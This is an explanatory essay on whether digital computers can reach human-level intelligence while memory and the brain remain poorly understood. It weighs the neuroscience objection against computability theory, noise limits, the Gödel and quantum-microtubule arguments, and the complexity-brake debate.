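# Can human-level intelligence be built in digital computers when memory and the brain are so poorly understood?

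## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Human-level intelligence here means the ability to do the range of cognitive work that people do, about as well as they do it. AI companies usually call a machine with that ability artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and several are trying to build one in digital computers. Some people raise the objection from neuroscience, which is that human-level AI is impossible or far off because neuroscientists have no agreed account of how a brain stores a memory or produces a thought.

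A recent map of brain tissue has revived the objection. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a three-dimensional reconstruction of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The sample held 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses (the junctions through which nerve cells influence one another), according to Bowdoin College's *The Brainbow Connection* (2025). In February 2026 the industry commentator Aakash Gupta wrote on X that the work should "mass-humble every AI lab on the planet", as Business Today reported. Gupta argued that AI's networks are inspired by the brain, yet researchers still cannot decode the wiring of even a tiny piece of it. Gupta did not say that the laboratories would fail, but the writer Django Beatty, quoted at length in Tanglao's *Alchemy 2 Electric Boogaloo* (2025), came much closer to saying so. Beatty wrote that the dream of AGI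 "hits a wall that nobody talks about" here, because each synapse contains more than 1,000 different proteins, the map shows only a single moment, and nobody knows where to start on a model of how the tissue works.

The computer scientist Peter Kassan made this complaint in the mid-2000s, before the map existed. He wrote that neuroscience had no unifying theory and concluded, about AI, "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it."

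### The argument in steps

People who make the objection seldom write it out in full. As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. The human brain is the only clear example of human-level intelligence.
2. Neuroscience cannot yet say how a brain stores a memory or thinks.
3. To build human-level intelligence in a digital computer, people must first know how the brain produces it.
4. Neuroscience will not supply that knowledge soon, and may never supply it.
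5. So nobody will build human-level intelligence in a digital computer soon, and perhaps nobody ever will.

Many neuroscientists would grant the premises about their own field. For *Will we ever understand the brain*, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre put that question to twelve of them, and most suggested that a complete understanding may never be possible. But a builder might need far less. Jeff Lichtman, the neuroscientist who led the Harvard side of the mapping work, told Nautilus in *Neuroscience's existential crisis* that the word "understanding" "has to undergo an evolution". Because the word is so loose, it is easy to show that neuroscience lacks understanding in a very demanding sense and then assume that builders need that same kind of understanding.

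So the argument depends mostly on premise 3, that we must know how the brain works before building AGI. Beatty's passage moves directly from the chemistry of the synapse to a barrier for AGI, and it needs that premise to connect the two.

### How strong the claim is

The conclusion comes in three strengths, which need different evidence.

The strongest claim is that a digital computer can never have human-level intelligence. The computer scientist Peter Denning defends it in the 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, a computation can only start once someone has encoded data and instructions in a physical form that a machine can process. But much of what people know is tacit: they cannot put it into words or symbols. A virtuoso violinist can play beautifully and still be unable to tell a pupil how. Denning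 links this to neuroscience: "How we host tacit knowledge is largely a mystery."

This reasoning has a gap, because a machine might learn a skill from examples even if nobody can write the skill down. Denning expects artificial neural networks to form their own tacit knowledge, which people will be unable to read, but holds that it will stay alien to ours and below the human level. The dispute is then about how good such knowledge can get, and our ignorance of how humans hold theirs does not settle it.

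A weaker claim is that a computer might have human-level intelligence in principle, but nobody can build one that does until they understand the brain. Fast Company Middle East's *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain’s sensorimotor principles* comes close to this. Its author, a scientist who has studied brains for decades, holds that they "work on completely different principles than deep learning", the method behind today's AI, and that deep learning therefore cannot produce true intelligence. But the author is optimistic about how soon it can be built, thinks neuroscientists already know how brains learn continuously on little energy, and has a team building AI on the same principles. So the weaker claim implies a late date only for someone who is also pessimistic about neuroscience.

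The weakest claim, the delay claim, is that human-level AI will take longer than AI companies say. R&D World presented both sides in 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said the field was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called large language models (systems trained to predict text) "deeply flawed imitators" and described the investment in them as a trillion-dollar bet on a mistaken premise. Marcus's argument is based mostly on the mistakes these systems make and on doubts that more data and computing will fix them. Marcus also argues that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, but the case against the companies' timelines doesn't depend on any claim about synapses. Ignorance about the brain supports the delay claim only to the extent that building AI depends on knowledge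 of the brain.

A machine that did the whole range of human cognitive work would refute the impossibility claim. It would also refute the understanding-first claim, unless its builders had first worked out how brains think. The delay claim is about when such a machine will arrive, so a late arrival would support it.

### Where the argument comes from

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator, exchanging typed messages, tries to tell a machine from a person. He wanted to allow for a machine that works even though its engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they built it by largely experimental methods. The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, compared computers with the nervous system in *The Computer and the Brain*, an unfinished set of lectures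 published in May 1958, after his death (MacTutor, *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*). In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *Brain Wars*, he suggested that mathematics as people know it may be only "a secondary language" built on the one the nervous system really uses. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against the forecast that a "singularity", a runaway advance driven by superhuman AI, would arrive around 2045. They wrote that the necessary software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in the blog alfin2200, 2011), and that a "complexity brake" slows the search for that understanding.

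### Intelligence is a separate question from consciousness

Intelligence concerns what a system can do, while consciousness concerns whether it has experiences. Writers on both sides often conflate the two. The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, argues that consciousness arises in the brainstem, the oldest part of the brain, that body chemistry and emotion shape it throughout, and that no algorithm captures it. If all of that is right, a computer doing a lawyer's work might feel nothing. Concluding that the computer could not do the work requires a further argument that the work requires feeling.

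The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* shows how a person can answer the two questions differently. It argues that AI has already moved away from the brain as a model and will successfully continue to do so. It also argues that most current theories of consciousness seem to rule out sentience in conventional digital computers. In one of its examples, someone claims that a network is conscious, and an engineer slows the clock of the computer running it to one cycle per year. Whether the network would then stay frozen in one subjective state for a year is a real puzzle for theories of experience. But the slower clock doesn't change the network's ability, apart from its speed, because the computer still produces exactly the same outputs.

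### Matching a brain is different from copying one

A simulation is a model that matches a system's outputs, whatever happens inside the model. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal steps, at some chosen level of detail. Human-level intelligence, as defined above, requires only matching human abilities.

Arguments about the brain's scale tend to assume that building intelligence means copying the brain. Kassan estimated that a program with just one line of code for each synapse in the cortex would be about 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, and put the chance of completing it at effectively zero. This may well be fair for engineers writing a cortex by hand, but it has little to do with systems whose connections a computer adjusts automatically, as in today's networks.

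On a related point, the LessWrong essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* argues that a single circuit's biological machinery can be enormously complicated, but the useful part of the relation between its inputs and outputs cannot be. This is a conjecture about brains, and a reader could doubt it, but anyone who concludes that an ability can't be built because the tissue behind it is complicated has to deny it.

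### Neurons, synapses and kinds of memory

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* describes how they signal. Molecules called neurotransmitters cross the small gap at a synapse and reach the receiving neuron's branches, or dendrites. Some push the neuron towards activity and others hold it back. When the push is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, a sharp burst of electricity that runs down its long fibre, the axon, and triggers the release of neurotransmitters onto further neurons. The rate of firing can also carry information. For example, one neuron in maggots fires faster the more the body stretches. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs.

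Even the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, is uncertain. Quanta puts it at 100 trillion, while the Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* gives roughly 600 trillion, based on 86 billion neurons with about 7,000 connections each.

Synapses change with use. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that use strengthens the pathways between neurons and disuse weakens them. Synaptic plasticity is a lasting change in the strength or number of synapses caused by activity, and most neuroscientists suspect that long-term memory depends on it. Lichtman gave one reason in Harvard Magazine's *Mapping the Human Brain* (2024). A child who falls through the ice of a pond can lose all brain activity for a while and still have their earlier memories after being rescued. Lasting memories therefore cannot consist of ongoing spikes alone, and something in the brain's physical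 structure must hold them. We cannot tell from this example which structure holds which memory. The physical trace that a particular memory leaves is called an engram, and researchers have searched for engrams directly in laboratory experiments on animals.

"Memory" also covers several abilities. Working memory holds a few items in mind for seconds, such as a phone number one is about to dial. Episodic memory is memory for events in one's own life, such as a particular birthday. Skill memory is knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, often without being able to explain it. Memory for facts is a fourth kind. Someone who says that neuroscience does not understand memory may mean any of these, and a machine might match people in one and do much worse in another.

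### Digital computers and artificial neural networks

Turing's description of the digital computer is still useful. The computer has a store, which holds information; an executive unit, which carries out simple operations; and a control, which makes sure the machine follows its instructions in the right order. The store also holds these instructions, and writing them is called programming. A typical instruction is to add the number in one position in the store to the number in another and put the result back. Another kind is to jump to a different instruction if some position contains zero, which lets the machine repeat a procedure until some condition holds.

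An artificial neural network is a program of this kind, but the instructions contain very little of what the network can do. They describe simple connected units, each of which takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and f might give 1 for a sum above zero and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights. Take a unit with weights 0.5 and −0.2 and two inputs, both equal to 1. The sum is 0.3, so the output is 1. If the right answer was 0, a simple training rule changes each weight by a small step times the error times the input:

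new weight = old weight + step × (right answer − output) × input

With a step of 0.2, the weights become 0.3 and −0.4, the sum falls to −0.1, and the unit now correctly outputs 0. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron was the first machine to learn in roughly this way. It predicted whether the next hole in a punched card would be on the left or the right.

In networks with many layers, a method called backpropagation works out how much each weight in every layer contributed to the error. It calculates how the total error E would change with a tiny change in each weight w, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error (w becomes w − η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step). Large language models are trained this way on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word.

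Artificial neural networks resemble the brain only loosely. They store information in the strengths of connections, an idea that AI took from neuroscience. But backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience, and Quanta Magazine reports that a modern network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Their memory also differs from the brain's. The Transmitter explains that the transformer, the design behind most language models, has no internal working memory. The model adds each new word to the input and processes the lengthened text again, so the text serves as its memory. A model's context window is the amount of input it can take into account at one time.

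### Three routes to human-level AI

People have proposed three main ways to build a machine with human-level intelligence. Engineers can train a large network on data and keep improving the network, the data and the training until it reaches that level. Researchers can reverse-engineer the brain's learning methods and write programs that use them. Or they can emulate a brain by scanning one in fine detail and running a model that reproduces its internal steps.

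The objection from neuroscience applies to these approaches to very different degrees. Emulation needs an accurate map of the brain and good models of how neurons and synapses behave, though perhaps no theory of thought, so the labour of mapping one cubic millimetre is direct evidence of how far off emulation is. Reverse-engineering needs the brain's principles but can do without most of the detail. Not all its advocates regard it as the only way. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) call for investment in research joining neuroscience and AI to "accelerate progress", a more modest aim than making progress possible.

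Training a system on data is the approach that depends least on neuroscience. It may still fail for other reasons, or it may need some principle that only brain research will uncover. But engineers can build such a system without understanding it. The Transmitter points out that OpenAI can read every weight in ChatGPT, yet knowing the weights has not led to an immediate or deep understanding of how the system works.

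## Whether a digital computer could in principle do what a brain does

All three routes to human-level AI end with a program running on a digital computer. If human thinking depends on something that no such program can reproduce, all three will fail, however much neuroscience improves. Anyone who argues that it does has to name something about the brain and show that digital machines cannot match its effects. Over the past seventy years or so, people have proposed continuous signals, mathematical insight and quantum physics, and some have denied that brains compute at all.

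### The Church–Turing thesis and the claim about physics

People discussing this question often start from the Church–Turing thesis, and often overstate what it proves. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine, now called a Turing machine, with a finite number of internal states and an endless paper tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads the symbol on one square. That symbol and the machine's current state determine what it does next. It may change the symbol, move along the tape or switch to another state. An ordinary digital computer with enough memory can compute exactly what a Turing machine can.

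The thesis is that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person could do by rote, following exact instructions with pencil and paper and without insight. The logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim in the same year. Logicians have good reason to accept the thesis because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, every attempt to define rote calculation exactly has picked out the same class of functions.

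The Church-Turing thesis is about what a human clerk can calculate by following written instructions. It implies nothing about the clerk's neurons, which do not follow such instructions. The philosopher John Searle missed this when he wrote that, given Church's thesis, it "follows trivially" that a digital computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the arguments Church and Turing gave for their theses do not support that conclusion.

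The case for digital minds needs the claim that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. Philosophers call this the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram, who put forward similar claims in 1985. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the thesis is true, a digital computer could in principle do what a brain does. Whether the thesis is true is an open question.

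The logician Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, proved in 1980 that a Turing machine can compute anything that a machine with discrete parts can, assuming a minimum size for the parts and a maximum speed for signals. His proof doesn't cover continuous systems, and the brain looks like one. There are also possible counterexamples to the broader claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying the three-dimensional wave equation can start from conditions that a computer can calculate and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can simulate. Nobody knows whether nature ever produces those starting conditions. Other theorists have imagined a computer that uses the slowing of time by gravity to finish an infinite calculation. Neither case resembles a brain.

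Nobody has proved that a Turing machine can simulate a brain. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry called it an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that no Turing machine can compute. Supporters can say that computers routinely solve today's standard equations for neurons, and that nobody has found a brain process that requires such a function.

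The case for digital minds can also rest on a weaker claim than the full Deutsch–Wolfram thesis. In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) distinguishes a bold claim, that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical system does, from a modest one, that it can compute any function a physical system computes. He defends the modest claim, which is enough if thinking is a kind of computing. If thinking isn't computing, the case requires the bold claim, but only for brains, and only with enough accuracy to capture differences that affect what a person can do.

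For some abilities, one argument that a computer could in principle match a brain doesn't depend on physics. There are about 10^20,000 possible typed conversations of up to 10,000 characters using 100 different symbols. Because this number is finite and a Turing machine can hold any finite table, it could hold a table with a sensible reply for every possible conversation so far. A very simple program could then converse as well as a person by looking up each reply, regardless of how neurons work. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this sort in 1981. Nobody could build it, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

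Block's machine shows that "possible in principle" can mean very little in practice. Neither the Church–Turing thesis nor the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis limits how long a simulation takes or what resources it needs. The Extended Church–Turing thesis does concern speed. In one version, if some device solves a problem in T steps, a Turing machine can solve it in at most T^k steps, for some fixed k. Even if this is true, the simulation could be too slow to be practical. With k = 3, a process of a million steps could take 10^18 steps, or about 32 years on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. Quantum computers may also refute the Extended thesis. How much computing it would take to simulate a brain has to be measured and estimated.

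### Continuous signals and noise

A digital computer moves between separate states, while voltages and chemical concentrations in the brain vary smoothly. In 1950, Turing considered the objection that this difference prevents a computer from doing what a brain does. He agreed that the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine, and that a small error about the size of the impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it.

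His reply used a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, a calculator then in use. If someone asks it for the value of π, it will give a slightly wrong answer that a digital computer could not predict exactly. But the computer could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. The computer only has to give the right sort of answer, which is much easier than giving the identical one.

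That seems to be the right standard for brains too. A digital copy of someone's brain would soon stop having exactly the same thoughts as the original, because small differences can grow. But the original brain's thoughts would also differ if the same morning could be run twice with different random motion of its molecules, and the person would still be intelligent both times.

Turing took it for granted that the digital machine could get the spread of answers right. The best reason to believe this comes from noise, meaning random disturbance of a signal. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in the 1940s how much information a noisy signal can carry. For the standard bell-curve kind of noise, the limit is

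bits per sample = ½ · log₂(1 + S/N)

where S is the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. With a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, this gives ½ · log₂(1,001), or about 5 bits. Five bits are enough to tell apart 32 levels. The signal may take infinitely many values in between, but whatever receives it cannot reliably tell them apart, so the brain cannot use them to carry a message. Cleaner signals help surprisingly little: a ratio of a million gives only about 10 bits. Computers commonly store numbers to a precision of 24 bits, which by the same formula would do justice to a signal about 3 × 10^14 times as powerful as its noise.

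Smooth change over time is no harder to represent digitally than smooth change in size. A signal that contains no frequencies above 1,000 cycles per second is fully described by 2,000 samples per second. At 5 bits per sample, one signal needs 10,000 bits per second.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) likewise argue in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying brains into computers, that engineers can make the rounding errors of a digital model smaller than the noise already present in neurons. The argument puts no limit on how many signals a model has to track, which could be enormous. Rounding errors, unlike noise, can also all go in the same direction and build up, so a modeller has to check that the results stay the same with finer rounding. Neither problem is a reason to think that a digital machine can't do what a continuous brain does. If the noise itself turns out to be useful to the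 brain, a program can add random numbers, or take them from a physical source.

### Networks with infinitely precise weights

One mathematical result seems to suggest that a brain could do things a digital computer cannot. In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag proved that an artificial neural network of fixed size can compute things no Turing machine can, provided its weights can be any real numbers, with infinitely many digits. If the weights are ordinary fractions, the same kind of network can compute exactly what a Turing machine can.

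The extra power comes from information stored in the weight's digits. Given a list of all possible computer programs, one can define a weight whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. No Turing machine can work out the right digit for every program, but a network that starts with this weight can read the digits off one at a time. In outline, it doubles the number, checks whether the result has reached 1, subtracts 1 if it has, and repeats. The network doesn't work out the answers, because they were in the weight from the beginning, and somebody or something had to set that weight exactly right.

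Noise makes Siegelmann and Sontag's result about neural networks useless in practice. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000, only about the first five binary digits of a value get through, and the rest are lost. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that with common kinds of noise, these networks are less powerful than Turing machines and can do no more than a machine with a fixed, finite number of states. A laptop is also a machine of that kind, because its memory is limited. A brain would need a noise-free quantity to benefit from Siegelmann and Sontag's result, and nothing at body temperature appears to be noise-free.

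### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. It concerns programs that prove statements about whole numbers. Such a program is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. The argument goes roughly like this:

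1. Suppose some program F proves exactly those statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician can establish.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G, about whole numbers, that amounts to "F does not prove G".
3. If F is consistent, it does not prove G. (If it did, F could also check that proof, and so prove that G is false, which would make F inconsistent.) So G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
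5. The mathematician has then established something that F cannot prove, which contradicts step 1. F could have been any program, so no program matches the mathematician.

Unlike most of the objections, this one would rule out simulation if it were correct, because people would then have an ability that no digital computer can have.

The trouble is in step 4. The mathematician can see only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture everything the mathematician can establish, so it would be a program too vast and messy for anyone to check by reading it. Mathematicians may feel sure that their own reasoning is consistent, but they have been wrong before. Gottlob Frege spent years on axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

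Turing had already answered a version of this argument in 1950. He wrote that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased when a machine gives one. He added that a person can outdo only one machine at a time, and that while "there might be men cleverer than any given machine", other machines might be cleverer still.

Penrose responds to the point about mistakes by saying that mathematicians can find and correct them, so the argument should be about what they can establish in principle, once the errors are gone. But a program can also correct its errors, and no real brain has infinite patience or eventually corrects every mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* reports a wide consensus among philosophers and logicians that the Gödel argument has no force against the view that the mind is a computing system. Gödel drew a weaker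 conclusion than Lucas. He held that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve, and the theorem alone doesn't establish which.

### Quantum processes in the brain

Penrose inferred that something physical in the brain must be impossible to compute, and looked for it. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff settled on microtubules, hollow protein cylinders about 24 nanometres across that help cells keep their shape. The protein units in a microtubule can switch between two states. Penrose and Hameroff propose that these units enter a quantum superposition, in which each is in both states at once, and that many units act together as a quantum computer. In their theory, gravity eventually makes the superposition collapse into one definite state, and no algorithm can calculate the outcome.

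People often confuse the claim that the brain uses quantum effects to think with the claim that quantum collapse is uncomputable. Only the second challenges the idea that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain. Quantum effects alone would not prevent simulation, because a digital computer can solve the equations of quantum mechanics. But the simulation could require impractical computing resources, since an arbitrary superposition of just 300 two-state units takes 2^300 numbers to describe, or about 2 × 10^90. Engineers might then need quantum computers to match a brain. The claim that collapse is uncomputable is a conjecture about new physics, and the main argument for it is the Gödel argument.

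The claim that the brain uses quantum effects is easier to test. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long a superposition in the brain would last. Anything that carries away information about which state a system is in destroys the superposition, a process called decoherence. If a neuron is in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions are both inside and outside the cell membrane, in positions roughly 10 nanometres apart. One collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to reveal an ion's position, so if there are N ions and each collides Λ times per second, the superposition lasts about 1/(NΛ) seconds.

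A superposition would last about 10^-20 seconds in a neuron and, Tegmark found, about 10^-13 seconds in a microtubule. Speech, thought and movement take roughly a hundredth of a second to a second, so either superposition would have to last more than ten billion times longer to play a part in them. This conclusion does not depend much on the details, since even an imaginary neuron that fired by moving a single ion would lose its superposition in about 10^-14 seconds.

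Defenders of the quantum proposal have replied in two ways. Hameroff and colleagues disputed the decoherence times and in 2002 calculated 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds for microtubules, with longer times possible if the cell shields them. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 paper that recalculated the times, found a mistake about temperature in earlier criticism of Tegmark by Hameroff and the physicist Jack Tuszynski. The physicist Henry Stapp instead accepts rapid decoherence. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), which has the same title as Tegmark's paper, builds it into Stapp's theory of how the mind acts on the brain. Stapp states that the quantum effects in this theory are not the ones that quantum computers use, so the theory gives no reason to expect the brain to have a quantum computer's speed.

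Two experiments have brought microtubules more favorable attention since 2024. In one, Babcock, Kurian and colleagues shone ultraviolet light on tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules, and measured how efficiently it emitted light in response. The efficiency rose when the tubulin assembled into microtubules. This fits a quantum effect called superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together, and it happened at ordinary temperatures, which surprised some physicists. But emitting light together for a tiny fraction of a second is far from computing, and the samples were purified proteins, not living neurons.

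In the other experiment, Khan, Wiest and colleagues gave rats epothilone B, a drug that binds to microtubules and stabilises them, and then exposed them to an anaesthetic gas. The rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex that turns them upright, a usual sign of unconsciousness in rodents. The result suggests that the anaesthetic works partly through microtubules, and Wiest regards it as support for the quantum theory. But microtubules also carry materials inside neurons and support their structure, so a drug that stabilises them could change how neurons respond to anaesthetic without any quantum effect. The researchers did not measure superposition. Penrose's conclusion about digital machines also depends on something in the brain being uncomputable, and neither experiment provides evidence about that.

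### The claim that brains do not compute

Some critics say it is a mistake to compare the brain to a computer because the brain isn't one. From the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill does not consist in following rules. In his view, experienced drivers see what a situation requires and respond to it, and any list of rules meant to capture this skill would need more rules for when each one applied.

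Turing had taken up a similar argument. One rule might tell a driver to stop at a red light and another to go at a green one, but the rules conflict if a fault makes both lights appear together. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can be aware of and act on, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a human body. People may lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be entirely subject to laws of nature. A program that simulated a driver's neurons would contain no rule about traffic lights, and neither does an artificial neural network that has learned to drive from examples.

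Dreyfus's argument was a good one against the AI of the time, which relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. It doesn't extend to simulating the physics of the brain. Dreyfus granted that a computer might do that in principle, and his objection was the practical one that the calculation would be hopelessly large.

In *The empty brain*, an essay that Aeon published in May 2016, the psychologist Robert Epstein denied that brains process information or store memories. He wrote that we do not store words, create representations of what we see, or retrieve anything from memory registers: "Computers do all of these things, but organisms do not" (quoted in Downes, 2016). One of his examples is a baseball player running to catch a fly ball. The player keeps moving so that the ball stays in a constant visual relation to the surroundings, instead of calculating its path from its speed and angle.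 Epstein describes this as free of computation.

Epstein is right that nobody will find a copy of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a brain, if a copy means something like a recording. But whether the brain processes information depends a lot on what one means by information. Two months later, Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) disagreed with him, arguing that brains, like genomes and immune systems, do seem to process it. In Shannon's sense, a signal carries information whenever receiving it reduces uncertainty about something else. A spike in the optic nerve does this, and it doesn't require a stored copy of anything.

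Whether a digital computer could do what a brain does doesn't depend much on whether the brain itself computes. Even if Epstein is right that a fielder catches a ball without computing, an engineer could still give a robot a camera and a short program that moves it back when the ball drifts up in the picture and forward when the ball drifts down. The robot would then catch the ball by computing.

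Epstein has since developed a different theory. *Mind and brain*, on the website of his institute, the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, describes the brain as a transducer rather than a computer. A transducer turns one kind of signal into another, as a microphone turns sound into electricity. Computers can easily simulate microphones. A simulated brain would be missing something only if the real one received its thoughts from an outside source, and there is no good evidence that it does.

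The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the neuroscientist Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that the brain does compute, but in its own way, which is neither digital nor analog. Digital computing works on strings of symbols from a fixed list, where only the type and order of the symbols matter. Analog computing works on quantities that vary smoothly. Piccinini and Bahar argue that neural spikes fit neither definition, because they are separate all-or-nothing events, a bit like symbols, but their rate and timing, which vary smoothly, seem to be what matters.

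If the brain computes but not digitally, people should stop inferring that the mind is a digital program just because the brain computes. That would not prevent a digital computer from simulating the brain, because a computer doesn't have to be the same kind of thing as what it simulates. Forecasters, for example, simulate the weather on digital computers. To rule out simulation, a critic would have to show that the timing of spikes matters to unlimited precision, but noise limits the precision of timing just as it limits the precision of voltage.

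### Searle and Lerchner on what a simulation lacks

In the best-known argument against thinking machines, published in 1980, Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook and passes out answers so good that the people outside assume a native speaker wrote them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the person in the room runs one and doesn't understand Chinese. Philosophers still argue about this conclusion, but the thought experiment assumes such good answers from the start, so it gives no reason to think a computer couldn't produce them.

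Alexander Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) is similar in this respect. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but the paper does not give the company's views, as PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes. It starts from the claim that computation isn't something physics contains by itself. A chip's voltages change continuously, and they become ones and zeros only because somebody decides to treat one range as a 1 and another as a 0. Lerchner calls that somebody a mapmaker, and argues that the same sequence of voltages could stand for a melody, the melody backwards or a stream of share prices. A mapmaker must already have experiences, so on this view computation depends on consciousness and cannot produce it.

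The worry about mapping is old. According to CMS Notes' *Computing Machines and the Philosophy of Mind*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that if computing required only some mapping from physical states to a program's states, every ordinary open system would run every program with finitely many states. Most philosophers respond by adding conditions on which mappings count. Lerchner thinks such conditions reintroduce the mapmaker. Others reject the conclusion outright, as does the LessWrong essay *Computation enables action*, whose author sees nothing magical about biological brains.

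Lerchner rightly points out that a graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis in detail without making a single molecule of glucose. If consciousness is like glucose, a simulated brain may have none. But a good deal of cognitive work is more like arithmetic, where a simulation produces the real result. A simulated calculator that adds 17 and 25 gets 42, just as a real one does. A translation or a proof is equally usable whether it came from neurons or from a simulation of them, even if voltages count as symbols only when someone interprets them.

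Lerchner also accepts that engineers may well develop highly capable AGI, which the paper describes as "a highly sophisticated, non-sentient tool".

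## Whether a mind must be understood before it can be built

Even if some program could give a digital computer human-level intelligence, somebody would still have to find it. The objection from neuroscience depends on the premise that nobody will find it without first learning how the brain produces intelligence.

### The complexity brake

The best-known defence of this premise is Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's 2011 article arguing against a singularity by 2045, a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they held that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that people could get the software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought that none of these would happen by 2045.

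Allen and Greaves's main reason was the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance uncovers more to explain. Allen and Greaves thought this problem was especially severe for the brain. A computer has billions of identical transistors, but evolution and the environment have refined every circuit in the brain individually, according to a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*.

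Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports the neuroscientist Christof Koch's estimate of how long it would take to analyze the interactions among a brain's parts. The estimate is based on the number of ways the parts of a system can be grouped. Three parts can be grouped in 5 ways, and ten parts in 115,975 ways. For 2 million neurons in the visual cortex, the analysis would take about 10 million years, even with computers that keep getting faster. This assumes that researchers have to check every possible grouping. They wouldn't have to if most parts interact with only a few others, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

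Even small neural circuits can be hard to understand after their wiring has been mapped. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives examples in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020). About thirty neurons control the rhythm of a lobster's stomach. Biologists have a complete map of their connections and have studied them for decades, but still cannot fully explain how the circuit works. Researchers have also debated two theories of how the eye detects motion for over half a century, and a 2017 wiring map of the relevant cells in the fruit fly did not settle the debate.

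Kurzweil replied, as quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), that the brain cannot have a separate design for every circuit. That would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, but the genome's 3 billion letters hold only about 750 million, and Kurzweil estimated the design information at only tens of millions. The brain's connections must therefore come largely from repeated patterns.

The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this reasoning a year earlier in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He argued that the genome starts a process and that each later step adds information. Similarly, the number of transistors in a processor doesn't show that the software running on it must be simple.

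Kurzweil seems right that the genome cannot list the brain's connections one by one, but Myers also seems right that this doesn't make the brain easy to understand. Even a very short description can take people decades to understand. For example, researchers took until 2024 to settle which Turing machines with five internal states and two symbols eventually stop when started on a blank tape, although each machine's instructions fit on a single line.

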